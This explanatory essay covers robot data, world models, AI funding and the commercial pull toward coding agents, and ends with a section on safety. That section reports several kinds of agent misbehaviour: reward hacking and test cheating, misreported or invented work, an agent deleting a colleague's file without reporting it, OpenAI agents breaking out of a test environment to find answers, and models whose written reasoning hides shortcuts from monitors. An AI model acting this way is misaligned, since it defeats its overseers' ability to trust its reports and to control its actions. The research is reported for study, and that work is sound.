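Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, tried to measure the difference. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large model, according to Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. The largest general robot dataset he knew of held about one year. Larger ones have appeared since. *Being-H0.5* (2026) describes 14,000 hours from 30 kinds of robot, and *PrimeSim* (2026) describes 30,110 hours from 22 kinds. Converted into years of continuous recording, the figures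 compare as follows:

| Data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model | about 100,000 years |
| YouTube's videos | about 35,000 years |
| Ambi Robotics' package-sorting machines | 22 years |
| *PrimeSim* | 3.4 years |
| *Being-H0.5* | 1.6 years |

The two newest robot collections include some simulated data, but the largest general one is still about 29,000 times smaller than the web collection. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a model doesn't learn the same amount from an hour of reading as from an hour of folding towels. Goldberg's joking estimate that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away also depends on nobody speeding up the recording. Ten thousand robots running day and night would need ten years to record the same amount, but someone would have to buy them and find them enough varied work.

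The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) notes that a popular training method still needs around a hundred demonstrations per task, and that hundreds of demonstrations with one object won't prepare a robot for other objects of the same type. Simulation works well for walking and flying but is much less reliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Many internet videos show people using their hands, but they don't record the exact movements in three dimensions or the commands a robot's motors would need.

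Cars largely avoid this problem because they are not supposed to touch anything. They also share roughly the same controls, whereas a robot arm with two fingers produces different data from one with five. Customers also have to buy, install and repair a robot arm, while OpenAI could send GPT-3's answers to any customer with an internet connection.

### Borrowing from language and video

OpenAI restarted its robotics group in 2024. Oitzman (2024), in *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group*, quotes a job advertisement for someone to train models for "our partners' robots". OpenAI, which had also invested in the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, later advertised for hardware engineers too. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* suggests that OpenAI may have found ways around its old data problem or simply seen a business opportunity.

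One way around the problem is to begin with a model that has already learned from the web. A vision-language-action model is a language model that can also process images and has been trained further on robot recordings to produce movements. Some versions treat a movement as a kind of word. Suppose a gripper can move 10 centimetres to either side, and developers divide this range into 200 one-millimetre steps, counted from the left. To move the gripper 3 centimetres right of centre, the model produces "130" just as it would produce the next word of a sentence. The model may also recognise objects that never appeared in its robot training. However, robot recordings contain very little language. *Being-H0.5* had about 1,500 units of image for every unit of text, so it added ordinary questions about pictures to keep the model from forgetting what it knew.

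These models react to what is in front of them and often fail at long tasks. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, review attempts to fix this with a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, including in response to the robot's actions. The two kinds of model estimate different probabilities:

- robot model: P(next actions | present view, instruction)
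- world model: P(future states | present state, planned actions, instruction)

A state can be a set of camera images or a compressed description of the scene. With a world model, a robot can compare several possible movements before making one. It can also practise without moving at all:

1. The robot model looks at a real image and proposes a movement.
2. The world model generates the images that should follow.
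3. The robot model responds to those images, and the exchange continues until the attempt ends.
4. A scoring program judges the outcome, and training makes the movements in successful attempts more likely.

This is much like how AlphaZero learned, except that AlphaZero was given the exact rules of chess. A world model has to learn its rules from data, and its mistakes accumulate. If each predicted step has a 99 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps of a sequence are right is only 37 percent. The robot may also learn to exploit a mistake in the model, such as a cup that sticks to its fingers. Hou and colleagues stress that a realistic video is of little use if what it shows doesn't follow from the robot's actions.

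Many world models start from video generators, which have already learned from large video collections how things tend to move. *RxBrain* (2026) describes DreamZero, a system that uses such a generator to predict the future scene and the robot's actions together.

Language models can also produce robot data more directly. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), researchers used advanced reasoning models to operate robots and recorded the results. Robots trained on 20 human and 20 generated demonstrations per task succeeded as often as those trained on 40 human ones. But the researchers did not test robots trained on 20 human demonstrations alone, so the generated ones may have added nothing.

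### Investors return

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and started AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Three researchers from DeepMind's world-model team founded Emulate that August, and by mid-September they were negotiating to raise as much as $700 million. Later that month the chip company AMD announced that it would pay $8.2 billion in stock for World Labs, the start-up of Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet.

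These sums are not directly comparable, since one is cash raised, one was still under discussion and one is the price of a whole company. They are large for such young companies but small compared with spending on language models. AMI's $1 billion is about half a percent of the $205 billion that Alphabet expected to spend in 2026.

Emulate was about a month old when reports of its talks appeared, so investors were probably judging its founders more than its results. Licklider chose whom to fund at ARPA in much the same way. Less famous researchers get less money, as Aether AI shows. Its challenge to current methods is similarly ambitious, but it raised a fiftieth as much as AMI (Dina, 2026, *Aether AI raises $20mn to build causal world models*).

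### A rival to language models or an extension?

LeCun regards world models as a rival to language models. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argues that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. He wants a machine "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that picking up a coffee cup involves geometry, motion and contact, which he considers much more complex than predicting the next word.

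One reply is that the quantity of data is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it. Successive frames of video are nearly identical, while people usually write things down because they seem worth knowing. Hassabis once had doubts similar to LeCun's but now thinks he underestimated text. Robot models also benefit from what language models have learned. These robots' failures on long tasks support LeCun's view that something is missing, but researchers can add prediction to a language model without starting over.

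Most of the approaches that Hou and colleagues review combine the two. Like language models, video-based world models are pretrained on huge collections of data and need many parallel chips, so they appeal to chip companies whichever approach wins. Nvidia, which sells chips for language models, has its own world models and robot computers. It also invested in Reactor, a start-up that runs other companies' world models and has raised $74 million (Shao, 2026, *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models*). AMI is the clearest case of investors backing a rival approach, while much of the other money goes to extending the methods and equipment that language models already use.

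Customers may steer developers of world models away from robotics. Reactor sees robots as a major market, but the active projects it cites come from film studios, advertising platforms and streaming services. Film studios need scenes that look right, but robotics requires accurate physics, so that a badly held cup falls. If entertainment companies are the first to pay, developers will have more reason to improve how scenes look than how accurately they follow physics.

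Goldberg would rather start with robots that customers will already pay for. Waymo's taxis and the sorting machines of Ambi, a company he co-founded, combine learned models with conventional engineering and collect data while they work. Customers' payments therefore help fund the collection of data that a more general robot would need. He accepts Sutton's argument that learning will win eventually, but doubts that investors will wait very long.

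## What paying customers and investors have asked of language models since 2023

Robot companies are still looking for customers whose payments could fund the data they need, while language model companies found paying customers within months of ChatGPT's release. Most of these customers want work done and care little about AI methods, but their preferences have changed how companies train the models.

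### Who pays, and for what

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021. It is the best documented case because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives its earlier revenue as a yearly rate, which scales up a recent period's sales to a full year and so is not directly comparable with the revenue most public software companies report. The last row of the table is four times the third-quarter revenue of $17 billion given in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

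| Date | Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million |
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $68 billion |

Anthropic's operating expenses in that last quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, mainly because it had to rent extra computers at short notice. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the latest rate, mostly on computing. The companies that own the computers are also spending heavily. Alphabet expected to spend $205 billion in 2026, about three times Anthropic's yearly revenue at that rate, though not all of it is for AI.

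Capital spending is a bet on future demand, so it is weaker evidence of what customers want than revenue is. Some of it is also circular. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. All three have invested in Anthropic and resell its models, so they are building partly to fill orders from a company they help to finance.

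Coding earns the most money for Anthropic. Its coding program, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, about 18 percent of the company's revenue. That share excludes what the makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor, pay Anthropic to use the same models. Office workers bring in much less. Users at large companies who don't write code spend an average of under $75 a month, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. OpenAI depends more on the public, and 800 million people were using ChatGPT in early 2026.

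Customers have also pushed prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. According to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Claude Code can quickly become expensive, and some organisations have already cut back.

### Training on tests

Companies will pay more for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human input between steps. When a chatbot explains how to fix a program, the customer still has to make the fix, whereas a coding agent reads the existing files, writes a change, runs the program and corrects its own errors. According to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Anthropic aims to have millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that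 last for weeks.

Pretraining doesn't prepare a model well to write working code, because it teaches the model to predict what a programmer would type next, mistakes included. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards code that looks right to the person judging it. But programmers have long written automated tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct answer, and model developers can use the result as a reward instead.

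Suppose the task is to write a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. The model makes four attempts, and the computer tests each one on four years. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it gets every year right and 0 otherwise.

| Rule in the program | 2023 (no) | 2024 (yes) | 1900 (no) | 2000 (yes) | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every even year | right | right | wrong | right | 0 | −0.25 |
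| Divisible by 4 | right | right | wrong | right | 0 | −0.25 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | right | right | right | wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100, unless also by 400 | right | right | right | right | 1 | +0.75 |

To keep the arithmetic short, imagine that the model can write only these four programs. It gives each program a score s and chooses program k with probability

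e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3) + e^(s_4)).

All the scores start at 0, so each program has a 25 percent chance. Training then multiplies the last column by a step size, here 0.4, and adds the result to the scores. The correct program's score rises to 0.3 and the others fall to −0.1. The chance of writing the correct program is now 1.35 / (1.35 + 3 × 0.905), or about 33 percent.

A real model writes its program piece by piece, so training adjusts the network's weights to make each piece of the successful attempt more likely. It does the same for the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Developers repeat this over a great many problems.

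If all four attempts had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program, so this kind of training depends on pretraining to produce some early successes. The tests must also be thorough. If they had left out the year 1900, the program that accepts every even year would have earned the full reward. Agents can learn to cheat by exploiting gaps like this.

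In effect, the trial-and-error training that DeepMind had used for games, called reinforcement learning, became a second stage of training for language models, with tests instead of a game score. OpenAI released o1, its first model to rely heavily on this method, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the method had raised a pretrained model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent, without examples of human reasoning to imitate. Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, the following month. Researchers therefore had the method before coding agents made much money, although Microsoft's GitHub had been selling a simpler coding assistant since 2022 and had shown that programmers would pay.

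### Tasks with and without checkable answers

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Two recent benchmarks of scientific research support this view. In one, *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 research problems, and scored the results against an expert's solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts on 86 percent of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81 percent, mostly by adapting or combining established methods.

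For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-up papers in directions that scientists at American national laboratories planned to pursue. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, partly because meeting every condition on a list is harder than beating a single score. An integrity check also failed 114 of the papers, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

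In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan (2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of access to a language model for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.8, the main model in the study.

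The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, has found something similar. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives its latest results. One task was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

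Commercial demand probably explains only a small part of this gap. Models have made great progress in both coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, even though few customers pay for mathematical proofs. If demand were the main cause, models should also have become very good at ordinary office work, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Coding has a Compiler*, considers a far larger market than coding. Companies are trying to sell to that market. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January 2026 and told investors that customers were adopting it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. But no automatic test can determine whether a marketing plan is good, so developers have no clear reward to train on and buyers struggle to tell which model is better.

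Demand is more likely to affect how fast the gap grows. The problems and tests that developers use in training cost money, and a company under pressure to sell will start with the ones that improve its products soonest. Finding out whether a new research direction was a good choice can take years, a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months.

### OpenAI's priorities in 2026

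By early 2026, competition for users was affecting what OpenAI's researchers could work on. In the Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a republished Financial Times report, ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers must apply to top executives for computing power, and in the preceding months executives had often refused people who did not work on language models or given them too little to test their ideas. The teams making images and video also felt neglected. In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model, much as Pichai had done at Google after ChatGPT appeared.

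The report names three people who left over the change in strategy:

- **Jerry Tworek**, a vice-president of research, had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said the leadership rejected his requests for more staff and computing power.
- **Andrea Vallone**, who led research on how the models should behave, went to Anthropic. Two people said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT.
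- **Tom Cunningham**, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research toward work that promoted the company.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account. He said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the long-term research may also be on language models.

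Only Tworek's case clearly involved a choice between approaches, and the motive is disputed even there. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly disagreed with Tworek's method on scientific grounds and thought the existing design more promising. Pachocki may have been right, but a laboratory with spare computing power can let a senior researcher try an idea that the chief scientist doubts. One former employee said competition had made companies concentrate on what they already knew how to do.

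Investors did not seem to mind. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion at the time of the report to $852 billion later in the year, a figure given in the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, said the company was turning its technical lead into "platform lock-in", meaning people would stay with ChatGPT out of habit. This differs from Arthur's model, in which adopters are locked in to a technology, because ChatGPT's users are tied to a product whose underlying language model OpenAI could replace without asking them to switch.

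### Investors who accept a longer wait

Some investors have funded researchers who chose to work without customers. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their only planned product was a safe AI far more capable than people, and they promised that their work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell. Reuters reported that its investors included Alphabet and Nvidia, which also profit from language models.

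In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that making models larger was no longer enough and that the field needed new ideas. He still planned to go straight to superintelligence but was less sure of that plan, because he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually to show people what it could do. His company's protection from customer demands therefore depends partly on whether he continues to want it.

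David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026, the company raised about $1.1 billion to build a system that learns through reinforcement learning without human data. The gap between simulation and the real world is still a problem for this approach. It also lacks the early successes to learn from that pretraining provides for language models.

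These sums resemble those that investors have given to world-model companies. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were about $190 million a day. At that rate, Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would last 16 days and Ineffable's $1.1 billion about six. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, because Anthropic uses much of its computing power to answer customers, and Sutskever makes the same point about his larger competitors. A billion dollars is also about a hundred times what CIFAR spent on neural networks in ten years, so a good idea could get a serious trial if it first works on a modest scale.

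### What customers choose

Customers have pushed language models toward coding, longer tasks and lower prices. There is little sign that they chose language models over another approach, because nobody offered them another way to get the same work done. A company that buys a coding agent would presumably accept a completely different kind of AI if it wrote equally good software for less. In this respect, customers are less committed to an approach than DARPA was to expert systems or the Japanese ministry was to logic programming.

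But customers' payments still strengthen whichever approach they happen to be buying. Anthropic and OpenAI spend the money on more computing power, more training problems and better language models, which attract more customers. A new approach has to compete with language models already improved by this spending, much like a latecomer in Arthur's model. Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments also give it a strong reason to prefer whatever will earn revenue soon, although most of the chips it is paying for could train other kinds of neural network.

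Coding would probably have been a priority even without so many customers. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI is working toward what Chen calls "an automated researcher". Both plans, which customers did not ask for, require AI that writes excellent code and has good judgment about which research to pursue. Tests with checkable answers have so far been a poor way to teach that judgment. If that continues, the companies will have a reason to pay for a different method regardless of what their customers buy.

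## What the dominance of language models has meant for safety

Customers and investors backed language models because the models did useful work. This choice affected safety, though there is little sign that safety was a reason for it. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind both relied mainly on agents that learn from reward, which carry different risks from language models. The risks of AI include misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person directs a working system to do harm.

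Any comparison of the safety of language models and agents trained only by reward relies on uneven evidence. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, while agents trained only by reward have been used almost entirely in games, simulators and a few industrial jobs. Claims about what such agents would do at a larger scale are mostly conjecture.

| | Language models | Agents trained only by reward | Evidence |
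|---|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Instructions in ordinary language, plus later training | A score that developers define | Experiments on both, but only with narrow reward-trained agents |
| Readable reasoning | Often, though less reliably than in 2025 | None in words | Direct observation |
| Dangerous knowledge | Much of what is on the web | Only what the training environment teaches | Direct observation of narrow agents, conjecture about general ones |
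| Speed of spread | Hundreds of millions of users within about three years | Very slow so far | Direct observation, but a more useful agent might spread just as fast |

### The boat race and the language agent

OpenAI's 2016 boat-racing agent is a simple example of a badly chosen reward. The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

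Suppose, for example, that a run lasts two minutes and each target is worth 10 points. A boat that completes the course hits 20 targets and earns 200 points. A boat that circles the lagoon every 12 seconds hits three targets per circle, so ten circles earn 300 points. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the scoring mistakenly rewarded circling more than completing the course.

Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, a payment along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best, but one kind does not. Give each place on the course a value Φ that rises toward the finish, and pay the boat for the change in value when it moves from s to s′. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, then

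extra reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent that circles back to its starting point earns nothing, because its gains and losses in progress cancel. This would have stopped the boat from circling, since a race has an obvious measure of progress, but most of the work people want from an assistant has no such measure.

A language model can take its goal from a sentence instead. In 2023 two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argued that this was a fortunate development. Their "language agent" is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan, record what has happened and choose the next action. It stores its goals, beliefs and plans as text. They argue that this design eases three problems:

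- **Reward misspecification**, as in the boat race. Developers can write "finish the race", and the language model already has a good idea of what people mean by that.
- **Goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. If a coin is always at the right-hand end of a game level, an agent may learn to run right and then ignore a coin on the left. A language agent's goal is the sentence it received, so it does not have to infer one from rewards.
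- **Uninterpretability**. People can open the file and read the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents should reduce one's estimate of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, assuming someone builds artificial general intelligence, by about a factor of ten, for example from 20 percent to 2 percent. They based this factor on judgment rather than an experiment.

Their argument also depends heavily on the language model inside the agent. A written plan is useful to an overseer only if the model follows it. A reader on the AI Alignment Forum pointed out that Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a somewhat similar design, and had proposed protections with significant drawbacks. The argument was stronger in 2023, when language models got most of their abilities from pretraining. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning.

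### Reinforcement learning brings cheating back

A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can sometimes earn the reward by exploiting a gap in them, much as the boat exploited its score. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and other environments, and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

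| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All of these are language models, so the choice of approach can't explain a nearly eightyfold difference between the best and the worst. Google's models alone range from 8 to 63 percent. How a company trains and tests its models evidently matters a lot, and customers who give agents real work have a reason to pay for honest ones. But the figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since Gray Swan did not compare each model with a version trained without it.

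Low rates on one test may not carry over to harder or less familiar tasks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. The same month, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) mentions this incident in its report on Gray Swan's results, and adds that Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

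The boat's network had no information about what a race is for, whereas a language model usually has enough information to tell that a user would object to a faked result. Reinforcement learning can still make the faked result more likely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that language models would make goals much easier to explain. It has turned out to be harder to make a model act on the explanation when a shortcut earns more reward.

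Language models can also pick up cheating from one another, because they tend to imitate what they read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents based on six leading models could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated when the record was empty and 94 percent cheated when it showed an accepted cheat. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

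The cheating carried over to new work. When given a different problem and an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, while 2 percent of the others did. Vaid's instructions made cheating tempting, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often agents would cheat in ordinary office work. The differences between groups are better evidence, because some of the experiments changed only the label on the cheat. An Atari-playing agent has no comparable way to pick up bad habits from another agent's notes.

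### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so someone who wants to catch an agent cheating can read that reasoning as well as look at its actions. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, which limits how many steps of a calculation can follow one another. A result from the last layer can return to the first only through a word the model has written. To solve a problem that needs more steps than that, the model has to put some of its working into text, where a person or another program can check it.

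In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called being able to read a model's reasoning a "unique opportunity" for safety, but a fragile one. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI, and included Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Wojciech Zaremba, who had led OpenAI's robotics team. Because some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed, they recommended using this monitoring alongside other methods. They also asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect their ability to monitor this reasoning.

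According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), developers could lose the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning if they change the rewards in reinforcement learning or adopt designs that pass long strings of numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next. The paper proposes tracking whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer.

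*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what Google discovered by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Much of the behaviour remained, but the model discussed its shortcuts less often and took more of them without mentioning them. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

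Even without such accidents, the opportunity to monitor models is shrinking. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at leaving out particular things when told to. They also more often consider whether they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Some of the tests gave models explicit instructions, so they measure what models can do, not how often they do it in normal use.

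Companies face a conflict because some of the improvements customers pay for can make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's own training methods. It found that better pretraining and some design changes let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour, but they led the OpenAI researchers to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

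Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 warning. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, and Pachocki himself warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Competition makes such a race likely, because a company may lose customers if keeping its model's reasoning readable makes the model slower or less capable than a competitor's.

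The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to write informative reasoning made it easier to monitor, even when its reasoning had already become less useful. Monitoring can fail because the text leaves something out, nobody can understand it, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text. The paper treats missing information as the most serious failure, which makes sense because even a better monitor can't read what was left out. It is not yet clear whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

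Even in decline, written reasoning gives overseers more information about how a system reaches its decisions than they have ever had from a game-playing agent. DeepMind could list the moves AlphaZero's search had examined and the value it gave each one, but the network computed those values using millions of numbers, with no reasons written out. Commentators misjudged AlphaGo's most famous move because the program gave no explanation in words. A more general agent trained only by reward might have learned to use language for its own purposes, but there is no particular reason to expect that people could have understood it.

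### Dangerous knowledge

Game-playing agents carried less risk of misuse than language models do. AlphaZero could play only three board games, which made it useless to criminals. A language model learns from a large part of the web, including material on weapons and on breaking into computers. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, distinguishes between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it provides that knowledge to users. It expects every leading model to have the knowledge eventually, because a system that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will also understand explosives.

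Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal offers weak protection once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further to remove the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the more thorough method of filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject and no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million words and word fragments. This made them more than ten times as resistant as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

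A model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search engine. The models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied a related idea to a much bigger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

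| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival with published weights | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57 points if the cyberattack material had been included. Removing that material prevented fewer than 10 of those points, about a sixth. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. So the removal probably affected only this later training, while *Deep Ignorance* filtered all the training data from the start. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming much more than biology does. A model that becomes very good at finding and fixing software errors, which customers pay for, also becomes better at exploiting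 them.

The same point weakens the case for reward-trained agents, which didn't know dangerous techniques because they were narrow. An agent that learned chemistry by running experiments, or programming by running code, would presumably discover such techniques without reading about them. Nobody can compare the two approaches fairly in this respect until someone builds a reward-trained agent with abilities as broad as a language model's.

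Misuse also complicates Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, because an agent that faithfully follows instructions will also follow a terrorist's. A critic named Yum therefore argued that making AI systems obedient could reduce safety overall. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shared many of Yum's concerns, but that the original claim covered only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. The claim could therefore be correct even if language models haven't made the world safer overall.

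### Mass use and flattery

Language models spread quickly because they work through the internet and people already know how to type a request. Published weights spread even more easily, and no company can recall them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI put models with published weights four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Any safeguard that exists only on a company's own servers therefore protects society for a few months. AISI calls the hacking ability of models with published weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

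None of this follows from text prediction itself. An agent trained on rewards is also a file that anyone can copy, so it would have spread just as fast if it had been as useful. Robots would have spread more slowly because somebody has to build each one.

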